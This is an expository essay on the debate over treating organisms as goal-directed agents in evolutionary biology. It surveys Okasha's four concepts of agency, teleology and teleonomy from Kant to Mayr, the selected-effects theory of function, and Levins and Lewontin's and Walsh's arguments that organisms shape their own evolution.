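# The debate over treating organisms as agents in evolutionary biology

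## What it means to call an organism an agent

To call an organism an agent is to say that it has goals and acts to reach them. Some biologists and philosophers think this is literally true of living things, including bacteria, and that evolutionary theory has suffered from leaving it out. Others think it is a useful way of talking, and still others think it is a confusion.

The plainest reading of a hare running from a fox is that the hare is trying to escape. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay, defends this reading. The hare had this particular goal only once the fox appeared; before that it was perhaps looking for food. Its genes helped build the nerves it runs with and may have made it cautious, but it is far from clear that they determine whether it darts left, darts right or hides. On this reading, the hare decides on the spot, based on what it perceives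 and has learned.

A biologist can also say that the hare behaves as if it were trying, without making any claim about what goes on inside the animal. The aim is to understand why hares run as they do. Running serves survival, much as it would if the hare had thought it over. The idea is old. As Baedke recounts in *The Organism* (2025), Immanuel Kant advised students of nature in 1790 to treat organisms as if they had purposes, without assuming that they do, until research into mechanisms caught up.

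"Trying" may instead be shorthand for an evolved mechanism. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told Quanta Magazine that talk of organisms' decisions is a compact way to refer to the machinery behind their behaviour. He thinks this machinery can be complex. It can respond to context and conflicting signals, so a hare's flexibility in fleeing is not by itself evidence against his view.

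People who hold these views disagree about how to interpret the hare's behaviour and what it implies for the theory of evolution, though they may agree about what the hare will do next.

### The evolutionary vocabulary

An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic make-up, and its phenotype is the set of traits it has, including its behaviour. Hares, for example, differ in how fast they run and how soon they bolt, and some of these differences are inherited. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that help organisms survive or breed become more common over the generations. An organism's fitness is roughly its capacity to survive and leave offspring.

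An adaptation is a trait that is present because natural selection favoured it for what it does. A hare's long hind legs are presumably an adaptation for running. Its blood is red because the molecule that carries oxygen happens to be red, so the redness is not an adaptation.

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Two genetically identical plants, for example, will grow differently in sun and in shade. Behaviour that varies with circumstances is also plastic. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, complained to Quanta Magazine that "agency" is very often just "a fancy synonym" for plasticity. In those cases, calling organisms agents only renames something biologists already knew.

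Teleology is the explanation of something by the end or purpose it serves, as in "hares have long legs in order to outrun foxes". Such explanations look suspect because the escape comes after the legs and so cannot have caused them. Natural selection resolves this problem because the escapes of past hares explain the legs of present ones. This leaves the goal-directedness of the living animal, which is its tendency to reach or keep a certain state from different starting points and despite disturbances. Many biologists call this tendency teleonomy, a term meant to avoid implying that ends cause anything.

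The Modern Synthesis of the 1930s and 1940s joined Darwin's account of selection to the genetics that began with Gregor Mendel. Standard evolutionary theory descends from it and explains evolution by changes in the genetic make-up of populations. By the middle of the century, according to Baedke, some population geneticists had come to see organisms as passive objects on which the forces of evolution act. Over the past three decades, researchers in several fields, including the study of how development evolves and how organisms alter their surroundings, have tried to put the organism back at the centre of biology. Much of the current interest in agency comes from this work.

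### Two claims under one word

Okasha distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The organisms-are-agents thesis is the claim that organisms really have some or all of the attributes of agency, such as making choices and learning about their surroundings. The organism-as-agent heuristic is the claim that treating organisms as if they were agents helps to explain their adaptations. The two claims are compatible, but a biologist can use the heuristic without having an opinion on the thesis.

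The thesis that organisms are agents and the heuristic of treating them as agents depend on different facts. Suppose a laboratory assembled a hare from raw materials, identical to a wild hare but without ancestors. It would bolt from foxes and hide in hedges. If such behavior makes the wild hare an agent, the manufactured hare is one too, because the thesis concerns what organisms do now. The heuristic would not apply to the manufactured hare, because it is a way of explaining traits by the selection that shaped them, and this hare's traits have no such history.

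Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) says the natural explanation is that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. He argues that the bee doesn't really want anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, and that it is obeying hormonal impulses. The explanation still works if "want" refers to the evolutionary function of eating the eggs. Biologists call an account of the mechanism behind a behaviour a proximate explanation, and an account of why the behaviour evolved an ultimate one. Attributing wants to the bee is a heuristic for ultimate explanation, and it is misleading if read as a description of the bee's nervous system.

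People also come to the two claims with different aims. Those who defend the thesis usually want to say what is distinctive about organisms, and many of them object to a biology centred on genes. Sultan (2021), writing with the biologist Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, proposes an agency perspective to fill gaps she sees in current accounts of inheritance, how phenotypes form, and where complex new traits come from. Those who favour the heuristic tend to be content with standard theory. They expect selection to produce organisms whose traits look well chosen, and they use agent-talk to work out what a good choice would be.

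Opponents of agency mainly attack the thesis. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticize as theoretically unsound the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that their target is very broad, though he agrees that such a bold claim would need strong proof. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that nothing in her view goes beyond material processes or implies conscious desire. The thesis therefore has a strong form, in which mechanisms cannot explain agency, and a modest form, in which agency is real but arises from mechanisms. An argument against the strong form may not refute the modest one.

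### Four concepts of agent

None of this settles what an agent is. Okasha finds four concepts in use, and they ask for very different things.

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that behaves, as opposed to having something happen to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the contrast with a captive rat. The immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat when it moves its paw towards a lever to get food, but outside the rat when a scientist picks up the paw and moves it. Hearts and cells are agents in this sense. A species is not, because extinction happens to a species when its members die.

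The concept of an intelligent agent comes from artificial intelligence, where it means anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest agents respond to stimuli according to fixed rules. More complex ones learn, or search among possible plans for one that reaches a goal.

The rational concept of agency comes from economics, where a rational agent is one whose choices maximise its utility. This condition concerns only the agent's choices. Suppose that an agent strictly ranks any two of a finite set of options, and that its rankings are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Then we can assign each option x a number u(x) such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The agent behaves as if it were maximising u, whether or not anything inside it represents u. No such function exists for an agent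 that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Philosophers of mind and action use the intentional concept, which is the most demanding. An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and can work out how to achieve its goals.

Four cases show how far apart these concepts lie.

| | Minimal | Intelligent | Rational | Intentional |
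|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only trivially | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No, on most views |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | Mixed evidence | Disputed |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |

A thermostat fits the intelligent concept because it senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. It is rational only in an empty sense, since a device with one rule never faces a series of choices that could show it to be inconsistent. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen also senses and responds. Okasha finds clear cases of choice within a lifetime in animals with nervous systems, even simple ones, which leaves open whether the bacterium is a rational agent. As for the intentional concept, he denies that the bacterium swims because it believes that oxygen lies ahead. A few biologists credit single cells with a kind of knowledge. Okasha does not dismiss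 them outright, but he doubts that what they describe is mental representation.

Honeybees are a hard case for treating organisms as rational agents. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes a test in which worker bees showed intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that ranged from short with a low sugar concentration to long with a high one. Preferences can seem irrational when they are not, because the value of an option depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option, as *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues. A hungry animal and a fed one can rank the same two foods differently without either being inconsistent, so an experimenter who does not control for hunger may record a contradiction where only the animal's hunger has changed. Other insects have shown transitive preferences. In *Mate choice in fruit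 flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies females from a set of genetically uniform lines and found that the males' choices ranked the lines in a single transitive order and let the males maximise their number of offspring.

It is harder still to judge whether a bee has beliefs. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* reports that bees failed to infer an overall ranking of odours from their training, and seemed to rely on how strongly they associated each odour with reward. This was a test of inference, which an animal can fail and still have transitive preferences. The study also notes that bees can learn abstract relations such as sameness, and can discriminate by number, including zero. Okasha's remark about simple nervous systems and rigid behaviour concerned egg-eating, and it would be rash to apply it to everything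 a bee does.

A person satisfies all four concepts, though the rational one only approximately. People change their minds and contradict themselves, so they do not always meet economists' consistency conditions.

Okasha finds that none of the four concepts captures what sets organisms apart. The minimal concept applies to almost everything, while the intentional one excludes most of life. The rational concept is about choice, which is not mainly what defenders of the thesis mean. The intelligent concept comes closest, since flexible pursuit of a goal is a large part of what they mean, but it also applies to thermostats, single cells within a body and the vertebrate immune system. He thinks the missing ingredient is autonomy. Quanta Magazine reports a definition from Sultan, Moczek and Walsh that partly captures it, in which an agent regulates its own structures and activities and so helps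 to keep itself going. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it regulates a room and does nothing to maintain itself.

This finding is a problem only for those who want agency to distinguish organisms from everything else. Some biologists say that cells and tissues are agents too, and they can accept the intelligent concept even though it applies so widely. The finding also doesn't affect the heuristic, which uses the more demanding concepts on the list. Biologists use the intentional concept as a metaphor when they say that a bee "wants" the queen's eggs to survive, and they use the rational concept when they model an animal as maximising its fitness.

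### Where the parties divide

Both sides of the debate accept that what organisms do can change the course of their evolution. Hares that move to a new habitat or take up a new food are exposed to different selection from then on, an effect that conventional theory calls behavioural drive. The two sides disagree about whether the animals' initiative is a cause in its own right. Defenders of agency argue that it is, and that a theory written in terms of gene frequencies leaves it out. Critics reply that earlier selection produced the exploring behaviour, so the standard theory already accounts for it.

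The parties also disagree about whether anyone can test a claim about an organism's goal. A hare that dashes for a hedge may be escaping a fox, making for cover, or drawing the fox away from its young, and its behaviour is consistent with all three. Okasha makes the general point that what a process does leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. One can settle the matter by asking which effect of the behaviour selection favoured, but then "goal" means no more than the function of an adaptation. DiFrisco thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless the organism can report its mental states. Sultan maintains that agency, once separated from conscious desire, is a testable hypothesis.

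Treating organisms as agents can be useful even if they are not agents. Gardner (2019) observes that logical problems that defeat most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals, and he expects biologists to notice more when they are free to think this way. This is a good reason to use the heuristic but a poor reason to believe that organisms are agents, because it depends on how humans reason. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give the example of the heart. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a perfectly good explanation for many purposes and saves a book's worth of detail on fluids and muscle. Yet a heart cannot maintain itself outside a body, and they consider it a poor candidate for having goals. They warn that people who find it convenient to speak as if something had goals may come to believe that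 it does.

The convenience of treating organisms as agents could still be evidence about the organisms themselves. Okasha argues that the heuristic works as well as it does because most of an organism's traits serve one overall end, which is a fact about organisms rather than their observers. This doesn't show that the organism itself has that end as its goal. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets a stricter requirement, that agency counts as a scientific concept only if it has a place among natural causes and is indispensable to explanation.

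## How twentieth-century biology replaced purpose with selection

Many biologists in the first half of the twentieth century distrusted explanations by purpose, because the word "teleology" had come to stand for doctrines they wanted to keep out of science. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts that the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things.

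One of these doctrines was design. Plato attributed the order of nature to a divine craftsman, and William Paley argued in 1802 that organs as intricate as the eye must have had a designer. Aristotle explained an animal's parts by what that kind of animal needs to live, without appealing to a craftsman.

Another was vitalism, the view that physics and chemistry can never fully explain living things. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch held that a factor he called entelechy steers an embryo's development, and the philosopher Henri Bergson thought that a vital impulse, the *élan vital*, drives evolution. Ernst Mayr, a Harvard biologist who helped build the Modern Synthesis, rejected both ideas. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) objected that such names only replace one unknown with another.

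Kant offered a way to keep purpose without these commitments by advising that organisms be treated as if they had purposes. He described an organism as an "organised and self-organising being", whose parts serve the whole and whose activity produces and maintains those parts. An anatomist who follows Kant's advice and finds a valve in a vein will ask what the valve is for, and may discover which way the blood flows. But the valve's usefulness doesn't explain how it got there. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, evolutionary biology took up the design of organisms, developmental biology took up their self-organisation, and purpose remained a heuristic in both fields.

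### Purpose as negative feedback

Another worry was that an end comes too late to cause what leads up to it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought this was the main reason teleology had been discredited, and that scientists had wrongly rejected purpose along with it. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

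"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event. It reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is corrected by signals from the goal while it is under way, like that of a target-seeking torpedo. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, even though its makers had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final state. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before new signals from the eye could reach the muscles.

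The correction works by negative feedback, in which the distance still to go controls the movement. Suppose a machine at position x has a goal at position g, and at each step it moves by k times the remaining error, g − x. After n steps the error is (1 − k)ⁿ times its starting value. If k is between 0 and 2, the error shrinks towards zero. If k is greater than 2, the machine overshoots by more each time and never settles. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described this kind of failure in a light-seeking machine and compared it to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

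In this account, no future event causes the machine's behavior, because the machine responds only to its present error. The account applies to animals and machines alike. Its weak point is the phrase "may interpret". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague, but thought the idea of purpose unavoidable, because a person who picks up a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract.

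Later philosophers, notably Ernest Nagel in 1977, tried to define goal-directedness more strictly by how a system behaves. They looked for systems that reach an end by various routes and compensate for disturbances. Okasha thinks these attempts have arguably failed. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, yet nobody wants to say it has a goal. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up, so there is no goal object to send it signals. Mayr also objected that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but does not make it goal-directed.

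The feedback account also does not explain where goals come from. An engineer chose the torpedo's target, and biologists needed another source for the goals of organisms.

### Teleonomy and the genetic programme

In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied daily rhythms, proposed the word "teleonomic" to show that biologists can describe end-directedness without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011), meaning one that brings things about. He thought the study of adaptation had suffered from its association with Aristotle, whom he wrongly took to believe that purposes help to produce the things that serve them, as if fish grew swim bladders because they needed to control their buoyancy.

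Mayr adopted the word three years later, in the essay that made the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes famous. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers:

- Warblers eat insects, and this one would have starved if it had stayed for the winter.
- It had inherited a constitution that responds to certain cues, which the screech owl nesting beside it had not.
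- The shortening days had made it ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air passed over that day.

The day length and the cold air are proximate causes, which act on the individual bird. The winter famine and the inherited constitution are ultimate causes, which reflect many generations of selection. Mayr held that a complete explanation needs both kinds, and that biologists had often quarrelled because one side was asking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. For example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then found that feeding thyroid gland to very young tadpoles makes them grow legs long before they could live on land. This finding identifies a trigger for leg growth but does not refute the claim about what the legs are for.

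Mayr explained a bird's purposeful behaviour by appealing to its genetic programme. Selection has favoured DNA that builds a nervous system which responds well to food, enemies and mates. The bird's purposiveness is therefore "purely mechanistic", no different in principle from that of a programmed computer. The programme need not fix every detail. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest, yet seeks out other cowbirds once it is independent, without ever having seen one, because it inherits something like a picture of its own kind. A newly hatched goose inherits only a readiness to acquire such a picture, and will accept as its parent the first moving thing that it can follow. Mayr later called the cowbird's kind of programme closed and the goose's open.

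Ernst Mayr wanted to restrict "teleonomic" to systems that run on a programme. Evolution has no programme, so it has no goal, however well adapted its products are. In 1974 he specified that the word applies to processes and behaviour, not to structures. As Okasha puts it, a stag's antlers are for something, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Because the programme exists before the behaviour starts, explaining goal-directed behaviour does not require a cause acting from the future.

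Other biologists used the word "teleonomy" differently. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod wrote in *Chance and Necessity* that all living beings are "endowed with a purpose or project". Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, takes this passage as a sign that biology never wholly rejected purpose. For Monod, the project was to transmit the information characteristic of the species, and any structure that served it was teleonomic. Mayr complained that this made teleonomy indistinguishable from adaptation. Williams, in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, proposed the word as the name of a science in which the first question about any trait would be "What is its function?"

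### When an effect counts as a function

George Williams thought that biologists had no agreed way to decide when an effect is a function, and relied on taste and intuition. His rule was to call an effect a function only when chance can be ruled out, which requires clear evidence of a mechanism designed by selection to produce it. Under this rule, biologists can say that a turtle leaves the sea to lay eggs, but not that a lemming enters the sea to commit suicide. A beneficial effect is not necessarily a function. Dawkins retells another of Williams's examples, in which a fox runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow and make each trip easier, but they are not adaptations for flattening snow, because any paws would do so.

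Williams applied the same caution to groups. He accepted that a hive of bees, which work in coordination, has a functional organisation, whereas a swarm of moths around a lamp is only a number of moths, each responding to the light. He criticised biologists who wrote that male birds of some species can live dangerously because fewer males are needed, since this assumes that the species has interests for its members to serve.

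Philosophers turned similar ideas into a definition of function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition is too broad. A pebble jamming a disused door may stay there because nobody can open the door and dislodge it, but jamming doors is not the pebble's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied function to inheritance and selection, which excludes the pebble. Millikan offered this as a theoretical definition that need not match what people mean by "function", while Neander argued that it captures what biologists mean by the word.

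Their view is the selected-effects theory. Doing F is the function of a trait T in an organism if and only if two conditions hold:

- Earlier copies of T did F in the organism's ancestors.
- Selection favoured T because it did F, and this helps to explain why the organism has T now.

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, and both can be beneficial, since a doctor who hears an odd beat may save the patient. But only pumping satisfies the second condition, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, who inherited such hearts. Those hearts also thumped, but selection would have favoured a silent heart just as much if it pumped equally well. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the sound is a by-product.

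The theory also explains why a heart that has stopped pumping counts as defective. Pumping is still its function, because its function depends on what hearts did in the organism's ancestors. This is harder to explain if function is defined only by what the heart does now.

Defining a trait's function by its history of selection creates problems. A hare made in a laboratory, with no ancestors, would have a heart that keeps it alive but has no function. The definition can also give traits outdated functions. Sterelny and Griffiths note in *Sex and Death* (1999) that flight stopped being adaptive for many birds in New Zealand, which had no native mammals except bats. If any past selection counts, flying is still the function of these birds' wings. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, so that a trait can lose its function.

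Biologists also use "function" without referring to evolutionary history. Ball reports that Mayr distinguished a descriptive sense of the word from a teleological one. An enzyme's function may be to convert alcohols into other chemicals, in the descriptive sense, or to detoxify them for the organism, in the teleological sense. The two senses came into conflict when the ENCODE project found that cells copy much of the human genome into RNA, although only about 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins. Some critics argued that a molecule has a real function only if evolution has conserved it.

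### Whether selection leaves anything unexplained

There is a strong case that feedback, inherited mechanisms and selection together fully explain purpose. This explanation covers a hare's behaviour as well as its anatomy. When a hare flees a fox, its nervous system detects the fox and keeps correcting the hare's course, without any future event causing it to do so. The hare has this nervous system because hares with slower or clumsier ones left fewer young. If the system breaks down, we can say it is failing to do what selection favoured it for. Saying that the hare is trying to escape is a convenient summary, but it is hard to say what further fact this adds about the hare.

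Organisms' mistakes also support this case. Williams points out that an instinct to choose the sweetest fruit used to lead people to ripe, nutritious food, and now leads many of us to eat too many sweets. A female stickleback, which normally does well to choose the most active and red-bellied male, prefers models of males with grotesquely exaggerated colours and proportions to more normal ones. These errors make sense if selection supplied simple rules that worked in ancestral conditions. They would be surprising if the stickleback's goal were successful reproduction itself. They don't rule out other goals, and she may well be seeking redness.

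The selected-effects theory is a good account of function, but it doesn't explain what makes behaviour goal-directed. Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that swim up and down each day. Experiments with lamps show that they are tracking the intensity of light, and he called this the goal of the behaviour. Its function is whatever benefit made selection favour it. Wright thought that the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton avoid predators. On either view, the history of selection explains what the swimming is for but not what the plankton are steering by, which had to be found by experiment.

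Mayr's programme was meant to fill this gap. Ball objects that Mayr defines "programs" so broadly that attributing one to an organism means only that it has goals and some means of pursuing them, without specifying a sequence of causes and effects. Saying that a programme guides a warbler does not specify what the bird measures or how its course changes in response, as saying that feedback guides a torpedo does. Nagel complained that the idea is also too broad because it includes the knee reflex, which is programmed but which nobody regards as goal-directed.

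Okasha calls Mayr's idea of a genetic programme "at best a metaphor". Genes are crucial causes of behaviour and development, but a genome is not a fixed set of instructions, since whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside it. Mayr calls some programmes open, but this does not help much because he still needs the programme to initiate the process.

Mayr was right that inherited differences explain why the warbler leaves and the owl stays, but they do not explain how either bird finds its way. The word "programme" mostly renames what needs explaining. Okasha prefers an explanation in which the organism has an inner state that represents its goal, compares that goal with its actual state, and acts to bring the two together. Some animals work this way. It is less clear that a tadpole's development into a frog does, unless its genes represent the adult form, which is controversial.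 The claim that nothing remains unexplained therefore depends on biologists finding the right mechanism in each case. They have often found it, but they do not have a single account that covers every case.

Kant's second theme was self-organisation, the organism's production and maintenance of itself. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that teleonomy and the selected-effects theory focus on design and leave this theme aside. Organisational accounts of function start from self-organisation, and base a part's function on how it currently helps to maintain the organism.

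### Whether Darwin removed teleology or gave it a basis

Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about how his theory affected the idea of purpose in biology. The American botanist Asa Gray wrote in 1874 that Darwin had done natural science a great service by bringing it back to teleology, and Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. Michael Ghiselin, a biologist and historian, has argued that Darwin used teleological language only for convenience. The historian James Lennox replies that Darwin was a teleologist because he explained traits by their usefulness.

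Mayr sided with Ghiselin. He wrote that when evolutionary biologists ask "why?", they mean "how come?" and not "what for?" If the selected-effects theory is right, they can mean both, because the escapes of past hares explain both how hares came to have long legs and what the legs are for. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argued that natural selection is mechanistic but that biology still needs teleological explanations, because selection produces structures and processes directed to ends.

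Darwin removed one kind of teleology from biology. His theory needs no designer and gives evolution no destination. But it also supplies a respectable reason to explain a trait by what it does. This gives biologists a basis for talking about the purposes of traits, but it doesn't settle whether the organism has purposes of its own.

If teleological explanation is respectable, biologists have less need for a substitute term such as teleonomy. Max Dresow and Alan Love, philosophers at the University of Minnesota, examined teleonomy in 2023 and concluded that it has little to offer as a replacement for teleology. They describe it as basically a synonym for goal-directedness, with no agreement about what it covers. They think it appealed to biologists who were trying to make adaptation scientifically respectable, and that it faded partly because its users had extended its meaning in different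 ways. Ball reports that they found it brings more confusion than clarity. They concede that it could usefully name the thing to be explained rather than a way of explaining it, but they find that context usually makes clear which of these a writer means.

### The return of teleonomy as a cause

Others have revived the term "teleonomy" to make a larger claim. *Evolution 'On Purpose'* (Corning, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) collects work by biologists and philosophers who hold that teleonomy is unique to living things and has greatly influenced the course of evolution. In *Autonomy and Development*, Rama finds the wider revival of teleology unsurprising, given that part of biology is moving towards an organism-centred perspective.

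Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" so that biologists could describe goal-directedness without treating goals as causes, and he and Mayr regarded goal-directed organisms as products of selection. Corning and colleagues think that goal-directed activity also helps to direct selection. This doesn't require anything to act from the future, because in behavioural drive animals adopt a new habit before the selection on them changes. Teleonomy can therefore be both a product and a cause of selection.

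Peter Corning, the volume's first editor, argued in 2019 that Mayr's distinction wrongly excludes proximate causes from evolution, because what organisms do is the underlying cause of natural selection. Dresow and Love reply that no Darwinian would deny that behaviour has this role. Selection can favour migration only if some birds migrate differently from others, and Mayr's distinction, which separates two kinds of question, is compatible with behaviour affecting survival. They give more weight to the claim that standard models underestimate how much behaviour and selection modify each other, an interaction the claim's defenders call reciprocal causation. But they doubt that the term "teleonomy" helps to study this interaction, because biologists already have the terms behaviour, plasticity and niche construction (organisms modifying their own or others' environments).

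Noble and Noble (2017) go further in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* and see no need to avoid the word "teleology." Denis Noble, a physiologist, also co-edited the 2023 volume. The paper's leading example is the immune system. When an unfamiliar microbe invades the body, certain immune cells begin to mutate the genes for their antibodies about a million times faster than normal. The individual mutations are random, but the cells mostly confine them to a small part of the genome. Cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply, and the others die.

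Noble and Noble regard the immune response as goal-directed, because the body detects a challenge, produces variation where it may help and keeps what works. They accept that ordinary selection produced this machinery, but argue that evolution is no longer purely neo-Darwinian once it exists. The immune system is good evidence that an organism can direct random variation towards a useful result, but much weaker evidence that organisms direct the evolution of their species, since an animal doesn't pass on to its offspring everything its immune cells have acquired.

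## The case that organisms pursue goals and shape their own evolution

A broader argument than the one from the immune system is that selection depends on the environment, which organisms partly determine. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in a 1983 essay, which he later reprinted in a book with the ecologist Richard Levins.

### Organisms and environments that change each other

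Levins and Lewontin (1983) argue in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* that Darwin's theory treats the organism as the object of two independent forces. Mutations arise inside it regardless of its needs, and an environment that changes by its own laws then determines which variants survive. They think Darwin had to separate these forces to free biology from the older idea that species change because their members strive to change, but that biology now has to restore the organism as a cause linking the two.

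Advocates of this view mainly object to the idea that the environment sets problems which organisms evolve to solve. A thrush breaks snail shells on stones, so the stones at the foot of a tree are part of its environment and the bark is not. The reverse is true for a woodpecker in the same tree. Breaking snail shells became a problem only when thrushes evolved into snail-eaters. It is also hard to say which ways of life are available before any animal has taken them up. No animal crawls on its stomach, lays eggs and eats grass, yet nothing about grassland rules out that way of life.

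Levins and Lewontin write the view they reject as a pair of equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organisms, such as the average values of a species' traits, and E is the state of the environment. The function f gives dO/dt, the rate at which the organisms evolve over time t, from both O and E. The function g gives dE/dt, the rate at which the environment changes, from E alone. We could therefore calculate the environment's future without knowing anything about the organisms, and then calculate how the organisms evolve in response.

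In the pair they prefer, the organisms also affect the environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Now we have to solve the two equations together, and neither the environment nor the organism is simply the cause of the other.

Suppose, for example, that a population of lizards performs best at body temperature O and lives at temperature E. O evolves towards E at a rate proportional to the gap, so dO/dt = a(E − O), where a is a positive constant. O starts at 30°C, and the climate has just warmed so that E is 36°C. If E stays there, O will rise to 36°C, as it would from any starting value. But lizards can move into the shade, which brings E closer to O. If dE/dt = b(O − E), where b measures how readily they move, both temperatures settle at (aE₀ + bO₀)/(a + b), where E₀ and O₀ are the starting values. If b is five times a, this is 31°C. The lizards' heat tolerance hardly evolves, because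 their behaviour has removed most of the selection for it.

Organisms' behavior can also speed up their evolution. Levins and Lewontin suggest that water was at first a marginal habitat for the land carnivores from which sea lions descend. A slight improvement in swimming led the animals to spend more of their lives in the water, which strengthened selection for limbs suited to swimming. This led to further improvement.

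Levins and Lewontin go too far when they conclude that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. The lizards, for example, did not warm the climate. A thrush that uses a stone also does something quite different from a beaver that dams a stream, since only the beaver changes the surroundings for other species. And as Levins and Lewontin point out, standard theory already had equations of the same form as the second pair, which biologists used for predators and prey because each is part of the other's environment.

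The equations don't refer to goals. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow under them, and hardwoods take their place. The pines change the conditions their offspring face, but presumably they aren't trying to. The equations therefore support the claim that organisms shape their own evolution, to whatever extent such feedback turns out to matter in nature, but the claim that organisms pursue goals needs a separate argument.

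### Goals, repertoires and affordances

Denis Walsh made that argument in his 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*. Ball introduces it by imagining a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. The laws of motion predict where the cannonball will land but not where the pigeon will go. The pigeon breaks no physical law, but it doesn't plummet partly because it doesn't want to. Walsh distinguishes object theories, which explain what things do by laws external to them, from agent theories, which explain what a system does by the purposes it is pursuing. He thinks biologists are averse to purpose, even though organisms are fundamentally purposive.

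Walsh's account of agency uses three terms:

- A goal is a state that a system tends to reach or keep across a range of conditions.
- A repertoire is the set of different responses the system can make.
- An affordance is what the surroundings offer to a system with that goal and those capacities, whether as an opportunity or as an obstacle. A crack in a wall affords shelter to a mouse but not to a horse.

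An agent is a system that responds to affordances, the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings, by using the responses it has available in ways that promote its goal. It doesn't need a mind to do this. *Stentor roeselii*, for example, is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself in ponds and feeds by sweeping water into its mouth. When something irritates it, it can bend away, reverse the beating of the hairs around its mouth, contract, or let go and swim off. Joseph Dexter and colleagues reported in 2019 that it switches between these responses in a non-random order, and that letting go tends to come last.

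Suppose that a *Stentor* has bent away from an irritant several times and then lets go. Walsh's kind of explanation runs as follows:

1. The cell has the goal of getting away from the irritant. We infer this from how it behaves in many situations.
2. It could have responded in several ways.
3. Letting go got it away from the irritant, whereas bending had not.
4. If bending had been enough, the cell would have stayed where it was.

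The fourth step matters most because it makes the cell's response depend on what would serve the goal. If a different response had served the goal, the cell would have made that one instead. The goal can therefore explain why the cell lets go rather than doing something else.

Each cause here comes before its effect. The irritant touches the cell, the contact changes the cell's internal state, and the changed state leads it to let go. The clean water it later swims into causes none of this. The cell's goal is a fact about how it is disposed to behave now, so it has that goal even if it never finds clean water. Walsh's account therefore avoids the problem of the salmon whose home stream has dried up.

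A complete description of the mechanism would cover what the cell does in every condition, including the fourth step, but it would apply only to *Stentor*. A hare escapes by entirely different machinery, and a biologist would have no reason to group the two mechanisms without knowing that they serve the same goal. Goals are therefore useful for generalising across species, but this doesn't show that they are anything more than the mechanisms. Walsh thinks goals matter for more than their usefulness. He writes that if agency is real and our theories have no room for it, our understanding of the world is "destined to be impoverished".

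The account is also hard to restrict to organisms. A thermostat seems to fit it, with a repertoire of two responses. One can reply that the target temperature is the owner's goal, not the thermostat's, but then the account needs a criterion for when a goal belongs to the system itself.

### Three gaps in gene-focused explanation

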